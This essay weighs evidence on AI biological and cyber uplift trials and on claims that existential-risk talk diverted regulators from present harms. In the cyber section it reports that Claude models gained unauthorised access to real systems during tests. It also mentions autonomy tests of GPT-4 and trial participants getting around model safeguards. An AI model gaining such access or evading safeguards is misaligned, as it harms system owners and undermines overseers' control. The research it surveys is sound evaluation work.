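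In August 2026, Google was preparing to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, closer to the company's lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team works on both kinds of harm. It tests models for weapons risks and studies how people interact with AI, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Two years earlier, Google had brought responsible-AI staff into DeepMind to be near the models. Some employees now fear that the team will lose that access and some of its independence.

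## Did stronger models and early uplift studies force the change?

When Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, nobody had published a controlled trial of whether a language model could help someone plan a biological attack. The first two trials came out in January 2024, after OpenAI had published its own framework, and neither found a statistically significant effect, so trial results can't have forced either company to act. In 2023 the companies had reason to prepare because there had been some worrying demonstrations and models were improving fast, but this evidence didn't prove that they had to.

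### What the companies had seen by 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. Its blog post on misuse five months earlier had not mentioned biological weapons, but it now sought specialists in chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk, as well as in fairness, law and disinformation. More than 50 experts took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

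For the weapons tests, the experts put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, without losing accuracy. But many of the model's answers were too vague to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, though the model could help people without scientific training find public information that was hard to locate. The experts chose the questions themselves and OpenAI published no scores, so the findings were closer to expert opinion than to measurement.

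Existing worries also influenced what OpenAI tested. It acknowledged that how it found experts probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". A company has to suspect a danger before it hires someone to look for it, so these tests can't fully separate the effect of stronger models from the effect of existing beliefs.

The next piece of evidence was the classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to which 1a3orn later traced many citations. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, who spent an hour questioning GPT-4 and other chatbots and then reported what they had found. The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic and outlined how scientists obtain such viruses.

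The exercise had no comparison group. The students had also already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics and could use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to say how much the chatbots helped them. Soice and colleagues called it a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. But they also predicted that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them, and a one-hour exercise is weak evidence for that.

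They also warned that a developer whose model helped cause a pandemic might owe damages greater than the company's entire value. An executive who had never thought about human extinction would still have reason to take that seriously. This supports the capability explanation, in which any competent developer would have responded.

Anthropic's own evidence came from biosecurity experts who spent more than 150 hours testing its models. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, says the work took six months, so it began around January, well before the White House commitments. The models sometimes gave detailed, accurate answers at an expert's level. This was rare in most areas but not all, and larger models seemed to do better. Anthropic thought the danger might become real in "the next two to three years".

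The company judged the added danger to be small but growing before it had measured any uplift. A comparison with a search engine was still among the experiments it wanted to run. It also said it was working on national security because governments already knew the subject and could collaborate on it, a practical reason unrelated to how dangerous the models were.

### Two trials in January 2024

For the RAND study, Mouton and colleagues put researchers into 12 teams of three to play attackers in one of four invented scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, while two could also use a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan. Three extra teams with different backgrounds also took part. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored each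 plan from 1 (completely unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws).

The experts scored each plan separately for biology and operations, and Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores using a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either part fails.

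Access to a model made no detectable difference. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 64% of the time. No team produced a workable plan, and all the scores lay between "untenable" and "problematic", according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*.

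But only four teams worked without a model, and Mouton and colleagues thought differences between team members probably mattered much more than access to a model. The study could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, run by OpenAI with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and the other 50 had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to both GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half access to only the internet. Everyone answered five questions about different stages of creating a biological threat. Outside specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

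| Average gain from GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, but they also had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

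Participants had at most five hours and did no laboratory work. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was already easy to find online. Since bioterrorism has still been rare, the company suspected that lack of laboratory access and expertise was a bigger obstacle than lack of information, as 1a3orn had argued.

### Why a non-significant result doesn't mean zero uplift

A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed if the model made no difference. If that would happen fairly often, chance could explain the gap, but researchers still can't rule out a real effect, especially in a small study.

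In OpenAI's study, the 25 experts using GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than the 25 without it. Suppose that individual scores typically lay about 1.5 points from their group's average, an invented figure. The standard error, or the typical size of a chance gap between two groups of 25, would then be 1.5 × √(2/25), or about 0.42 points. The observed gain is about twice that. Chance would produce a gain that large only about 2% of the time, so it would count as significant under the usual 5% standard.

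But OpenAI was making many comparisons, which raised the chance that one would look impressive by luck. It therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% standard by the number of comparisons. With five measures and two groups of people, OpenAI had at least ten comparisons, so each had to meet a standard of 0.5% or stricter. The same gain of 0.88 fails the 0.5% standard, because the imaginary data would now fit any true effect from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 2.

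OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the gain in accuracy in the actual trial would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

Corrections of this kind guard against false alarms, which is sensible when someone wants to sell a drug that may not work. But OpenAI pointed out that in a safety test, missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. The company also did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. It interpreted its result as "at most a mild uplift", and Walsh (2024) argued that even this may have been too confident. He made a similar criticism of RAND's claim that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because RAND had studied only planning.

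### Models overtake the virologists

A year later the models had improved a great deal. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about solving problems that come up in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them, according to METR (2026).

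The experts scored low partly because of the test's format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must identify all the true ones. That allows between 16 and 1,024 possible answers, so guessing rarely works. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the models faced the same format, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the experts to well above them within a year.

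Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether people could use this knowledge. In March 2025, it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given novices some uplift, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Claude Opus 4 followed two months later. In a trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards for the trial, and biodefence experts marked the plans. Participants who used Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

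Gupta and colleagues report a 2.53-fold improvement. The control group averaged 25%, according to Epoch AI, so the group with Opus 4 averaged about 63%. The gain was much bigger than any in OpenAI's trial the year before, although the two trials used different tasks and marking schemes. Zhang and colleagues criticised earlier trials of this type for using as few as 8 to 10 people. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out meaningful help to people with basic technical training, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

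### Novices at a screen and at a bench

In February 2026, two studies of novices reached very different results. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, tested 57 people on computer-based biology problems. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, usually did one long task each, with or without models.

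Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

A ratio like this can make a gain look larger than it is. Someone who goes from 5% to 21% is about four times as accurate but still gets most questions wrong. The participants also knew whether they had a model, a few found questions from public tests online, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't completely rule out that the control group secretly used AI. But these problems probably don't explain a fourfold difference.

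The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. A random half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The rest had only the internet.

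Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, although 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The group with models also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

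Very few people in either group finished, so the trial had little power to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a doubling of the odds of success would have produced a significant result only about 36% of the time. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a language model multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced success, to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect in the laboratory unlikely, but a smaller, useful effect is still possible.

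The participants' accounts help explain why the models' excellent test scores did not carry over to the laboratory. Models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for analysis.

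Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

According to METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors, the result surprised most of the specialists who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a later trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

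Trials like this are too slow to guide individual releases. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four frontier models came out while it was under way, so the companies had newer models by the time the results appeared.

### Later in 2026

Results with newer systems are still mixed. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading AI agents match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and software.

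Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon and asked participants for plans that could cause at least 100 casualties. Most participants had a little relevant education but no degree in the field. One group planned with public tools alone and another with a model from the start. A third planned without the model and then used it to revise the plan, so the researchers could tell whether the model helped people write a plan or improve one they already had. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's instructions sometimes earned expert-level ratings, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

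In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. They relied only on either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

This conclusion is hard to accept. Comparing two models can show whether the new one adds to an existing danger, but without an internet-only group it can't show that both are harmless. Reflection also acknowledged that the sample was small, that one result was an outlier and that the study's results were not statistically significant. Reflection treated a weak test as evidence of no effect, a mistake OpenAI had warned against in 2024.

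### What the tests leave out

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the biological tests published by eight developers. It complained mainly that a good score is hard to interpret. Anthropic later admitted the same about the quick biology quizzes it gives its own models.

Some quizzes also test the wrong skill. In one, the model has to find errors that the designers inserted into a published laboratory procedure, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Epoch AI thought the Virology Capabilities Test was much more informative, because it asks about practical problems whose answers are not supposed to be online.

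Company trials are hard to judge for a different reason: outsiders can't tell how they work. In the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as the sign of significant additional risk. With a control group at 25%, that would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the marks stop at 100%. Anthropic hadn't published the marking scheme, so readers couldn't tell whether the threshold made sense. Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons, but Epoch AI doubted that safety explained all of it. It also pointed out that developers have an incentive to test too little, because a bad result delays their product. That incentive would bias the published evidence towards reassurance, whereas a company using catastrophe as a distraction would want alarming results.

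Most of the tests also leave out the physical work. Skeptics stress the difficulty of getting a well-equipped laboratory without attracting notice and the importance of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. The evidence on tacit knowledge is mixed. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, with or without Claude. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, growing cells was easier than expected and the later steps were much harder.

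RAND has published opposing views. Its *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight. It cites a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the chemistry to make an explosive, and conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions. Conversations can't measure uplift any better than the MIT exercise could, but the Norwegian case shows that determined amateurs can succeed at difficult technical work.

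Epoch AI concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because nobody could rule out the danger.

### Cyberattacks

Cyber capability is easier to test than biological capability. A model can try to break into a real or simulated computer system, and testers can see whether it gets in. Attacks outside the laboratory also leave victims who can report them.

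In 2023 AI models were poor at cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain weaknesses in short pieces of software but was bad at writing code to exploit them. It could draft convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords, if someone supplied background on the target. For most technical steps in an attack, it was no better than existing tools, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless included cyberattacks in their policies that year.

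By June 2025, Anthropic was reporting that general-purpose models could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers. The models needed a specially built toolkit, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the success.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic was judging its own product, but withholding a model costs money, so the decision is stronger evidence than a warning would be. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during what were meant to be tests. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber ability in Astra.

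Criminals were also using AI. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to the news site CyberScoop. The agency said that AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. No comparable record exists for biology, where the evidence still consists of tests and trials.

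### Foresight in 2023, necessity later

The table sets the main evidence beside the companies' decisions.

| Date | Evidence | Company decisions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes its expert tests of GPT-4 | |
| June 2023 | MIT classroom exercise | |
| July 2023 | Anthropic reports small but growing biological risks | White House commitments |
| September 2023 | | Anthropic's first policy |
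| December 2023 | | OpenAI's first framework |
| January 2024 | RAND and OpenAI trials find no significant uplift | |
| Early 2025 | o3 outscores most virologists | |
| May 2025 | Opus 4 trial finds large gains in planning | Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards |
| February 2026 | Large gains for novices on computer tasks, no significant gain in the laboratory | |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview finds and exploits software weaknesses | Anthropic restricts access to it |

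The models of 2023 were not dangerous enough to compel anyone to act, so the strictest form of the capability explanation fails. Anthropic judged those models' effects to be small. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center test whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources, and the researchers found them ineffective at doing so. Both companies still included self-copying or autonomy in their policies.

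A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible, in which staff had good reason to expect dangerous models soon. In July 2023, Anthropic forecast such models in two to three years, or between July 2025 and July 2026. In May 2025, slightly earlier than forecast, the company found that it could no longer rule out a model giving serious help with a biological weapon. But the forecast was of a real danger, and the company had found only that it could not rule one out. The laboratory trial that summer found no significant uplift from models of the same generation.

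Preparing early also made practical sense. METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters that block weapons questions probably took teams of engineers months to make.

But foresight alone can't explain why the companies singled out these dangers. In 2023 the evidence of other harms was much stronger. The same OpenAI report that found limited help with weapons also found that GPT-4 reproduced stereotypes and stated falsehoods convincingly, and that an early version produced hate speech. If the companies had followed only the evidence, those harms would have been the first candidates for a rule that could stop a release. To put weapons first, they had to decide that a small chance of mass death mattered more than lesser harms that were frequent and well documented. That is a value judgement that test results could not settle, and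 many people outside effective altruism would make it too, including most security officials.

By 2025 the companies had less choice, because dropping their safeguards would have meant ignoring their own results. Their models passed the quizzes that had once provided reassurance, and a trial found large gains in planning. Cyber capability advanced even further, from GPT-4's failed exploits to break-ins at real organisations within about three years.

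## Was the aim to draw regulators away from present harms?

No public document shows an AI company planning to talk about catastrophe so that regulators would leave present harms alone. Critics infer such a plan from who stood to benefit. They are right that the companies already had expensive problems, and that promises about future dangers required little of them in 2023. There is much less evidence that worry about catastrophe drew attention away from present harms, and even less that the companies intended it to.

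The diversion argument has four premises:

1. AI companies faced costly rules or lawsuits over harms their products were already doing.
2. Rules on speculative harms would cost them less.
3. Attention to speculative harms takes attention away from present ones.
4. The companies promoted the speculative harms for that reason.

The effect of extinction warnings on regulators and the motive behind them need separate evidence, because fear of extinction could crowd out concern about discrimination even if every executive who voiced that fear was sincere.

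### Who makes the argument

The argument became prominent in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published the open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models. Four of the paper's co-authors objected, including Timnit Gebru, who had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) said that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the people and companies deploying it. It called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

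Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that the four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell, as saying that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. These complaints were mostly about effects and were aimed at a campaign group. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the letter.

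All three did sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that he thought most signers were sincere, but he saw two ways for their industry to gain. Warning about a hypothetical threat takes less sacrifice than fixing errors, bias and surveillance, and a technology that could end the world sounds too powerful for any business to ignore. In June, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, complained that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems that regulation needed to solve.

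The Berlin-based advocacy group AlgorithmWatch has come closest to alleging a deliberate strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argued that politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and that laws on these subjects threatened AI companies' profits. In this account, executives could point to future risks to make current ones look small and to present themselves as the only people able to control their creations.

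### Were future harms cheaper?

The companies did have costs to avoid. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and writers and artists were suing over copyright. Talk of catastrophe didn't remove the copyright liability, since two years later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Whether rules on catastrophe would have been cheaper depends on the rules. Calo predicted that action against extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers and donations to sympathetic computer scientists, which would cost very little compared with reversing job losses or environmental damage. Events soon partly supported his prediction. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and practices. That October the Forum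 announced an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million, about a thousandth of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Some of the fund's money came from philanthropists, including the early DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp explain why the risk of extinction might suit investors. Profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone, so the risk gives a company no financial reason to change what it sells today. This reasoning works for extinction but not for most of the hazards in the companies' policies, such as a cyberattack or an outbreak that kills thousands, because survivors could sue.

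As Yew and Judge (2025) point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Anthropic reassured its customers in 2023 that its new policy would "not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products". Anthropic could easily promise this because Claude 2 was below the threshold for stronger safeguards. A commitment to stop when a model becomes dangerous costs a developer little money until a model comes close to that point, whereas a commitment to stop discriminating would have cost money immediately.

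But a conditional promise can become a burden later, as it did when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 and restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. An executive who chose to focus on catastrophic risks purely because doing so imposed little burden would have been betting that the company's models would improve slowly, while telling investors they would improve quickly.

Some company staff also proposed rules that would have been expensive from the start. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for safety standards, compulsory reporting to regulators and outside scrutiny of models before release. They also raised the possibility of requiring licences to release the most capable models, and perhaps to develop them. The group included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough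 and that governments should also urgently address the risks of current systems. They didn't speak for their employers, so the proposal is better evidence of what safety staff wanted than of what management would accept.

### How voluntary tests can hold off laws

Yew and Judge make a more careful argument, which doesn't depend on companies distracting regulators or acting in bad faith. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's account of how the makers of file-sharing software designed it to get around copyright law. They think companies can also use technical work to influence laws that don't exist yet, and that safety evaluations serve this purpose.

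A company promises to add safeguards if its tests show that a model has become dangerously capable. It says the public can trust this promise because the tests are rigorous. But it also describes the science of testing as "nascent" and argues that lawmakers should therefore hold off on detailed rules and help the science mature. Governments, universities and company-backed funds then pay for more research on testing. This research makes the tests look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for relying on the voluntary promise.

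Yew and Judge give examples of each step. OpenAI told a government consultation in 2023 that methods for evaluating risk were nascent and that public effort should go into developing them. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to a California bill by calling the immaturity of these methods "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study evaluations. Britain's AI safety institute tests companies' models but often doesn't publish its findings or whether the company acted on them.

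This is a convincing account of how companies used their policies once they had them. But the California bill was about catastrophes. Amodei was asking for looser rules on the dangers his company warned about, so he was hardly using those dangers to draw lawmakers' attention away from bias in AI systems. He may also have been right about the science, since Anthropic later found its own capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies designed them to prevent regulation.

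They also draw on an older complaint by the scholar Rodrigo Ochigame, from 2019. After a run of scandals in 2018, technology companies began to promote "ethical AI". Ochigame argued that they did this to steer governments towards voluntary principles and technical fixes. For instance, a police force might be told to use "unbiased" facial recognition instead of facing strict limits on using it at all. In his view, companies most like rules that leave responsible behaviour voluntary, followed by rules that require technical adjustments without cutting much into profits.

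In Ochigame's account, the distraction was bias and fairness, the subjects to which critics of the catastrophic-hazard turn now want regulators to return. If both are right, companies will try to have any danger, present or speculative, handled by voluntary programmes rather than regulation. That makes it harder to explain why they would have needed to invoke extinction, since they already had the language of bias and fairness for avoiding regulation, and it was much less frightening to customers.

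### What policy experts and news reports describe

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who had watched the lobbying closely: congressional staff, academics, grant-makers and think-tank researchers in the United States and Europe. None of them worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, more than any other channel.

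Most of the interviewees' examples do not fit the diversion explanation. They said companies argued that regulation would help China win an AI race, that safety was at odds with innovation, and that open-source software drove economic growth. An AI ethics researcher did describe a diversion, saying that companies kept attention on text and image generation so that policing, surveillance and military uses went unnoticed. The same researcher complained that companies treated demographic diversity in generated images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics. In that example, one present harm drew attention away from other present harms.

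Some experts worried that Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments would in effect set the agenda for legislation, which supports Yew and Judge's account. But most feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and most did not think industry had captured American AI policy yet.

The figure of 15 out of 17 warrants some caution because interviewees saw a table of possible channels that included agenda-setting before they said which ones mattered, and the researchers found some interviewees through personal referrals. The work also came out of a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy has funded, so critics of that network may discount the findings.

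A larger catalogue, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, appeared in June 2026. It lists 27 mechanisms that can help companies capture regulation, from lobbying to ignoring the law, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, the researchers also found arguments that served to justify the companies' behaviour. They grouped these into 11 recurring narratives, none of which was about existential risk. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Others appealed to the national interest, to competitiveness or to the inconsistency of existing rules.

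If extinction was the industry's favourite distraction, the study should have found some mention of it. The absence counts against the diversion explanation, but less than it first seems to, because the study was not well suited to finding such mentions.

Birhane and colleagues took seventy-five of the articles from Reuters, choosing three periods around international AI summits. The first period began in October 2023, months after the pause letter and the extinction statement. The researchers kept only articles with words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "rule" in the title. Their list did not include "risk", "safety", "extinction" or "Anthropic", so the filter could easily have removed an article headlined with a warning about extinction before anybody read it.

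The coding may also have missed warnings of extinction, because Birhane and colleagues recorded a narrative only where it helped to justify capture. The narratives they found were mostly reasons not to regulate, whereas executives who warned of extinction were often asking for regulation. Exaggerated claims about AI's power could instead have been coded as "hyping technologies", which was one of the 27 mechanisms rather than a narrative.

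The total of 249 is also uncertain. The other 25 articles came from a private forum where researchers shared news, and they averaged about 3.2 instances each, compared with 2.3 for the Reuters articles. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their study is decent evidence that the usual case against AI regulation was economic from late 2023 onwards, but it provides little evidence about the spring of 2023, when the alleged diversion began.

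### Does one worry crowd out another?

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms has had one good experimental test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the items from real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

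Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction hypothesis were right, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

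| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | Just missed |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | No |

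Six of the seven changes are the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which had an adjusted p-value of 0.051. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few odd results were likely. The third experiment, which was larger and designed partly to check the earlier two, did not reproduce the fall. People in it also rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

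Participants read only five headlines and answered straight afterwards. Years of frightening coverage might have a different effect. The more serious limitation is that public concern is probably the wrong thing to measure. Someone can rate their concern about pandemics and biased hiring software at nine out of ten each, but a committee with ten free days for hearings has to choose how to divide them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

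Public opinion still matters a little, because voters put pressure on lawmakers. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in Britain. Reading about human extinction did less to make people willing to act than reading about any other AI harm tested. It scored 14 on an index where environmental damage scored 100. Extinction would therefore have been a poor choice for a company trying to stir up public outcry about something other than present harms, though it might have suited a company that wanted no outcry.

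### What happened to lawmakers' attention

The best-known answer to the distraction argument is that governments can deal with both kinds of harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why anyone should have to choose. Calo had anticipated this answer, writing that we can attend to both in theory, but that money and attention are finite and the extinction statement itself called for "priority".

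He is right that lawmakers' attention is finite, but a hearing on engineered viruses could take time from one on cryptocurrency or farm subsidies rather than one on discrimination. Worry about one danger of a technology may even lead lawmakers to examine its other dangers. We can only find out by looking at what lawmakers did.

American policy in 2023 shows little sign that concern about catastrophic hazards displaced concern about present harms. President Biden's executive order that October required safety tests of powerful models, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress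 introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

The critics have better evidence from Britain. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with dangers connected to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That is a reasonable division of labour, but most of the round tables on risk were still about the larger dangers. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias. By then, though, bias had become politically charged in Washington, so fear of catastrophe may have had little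 to do with that decision.

The British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Kayser-Bril's main evidence comes from the European Commission. A 2021 Commission document on AI did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

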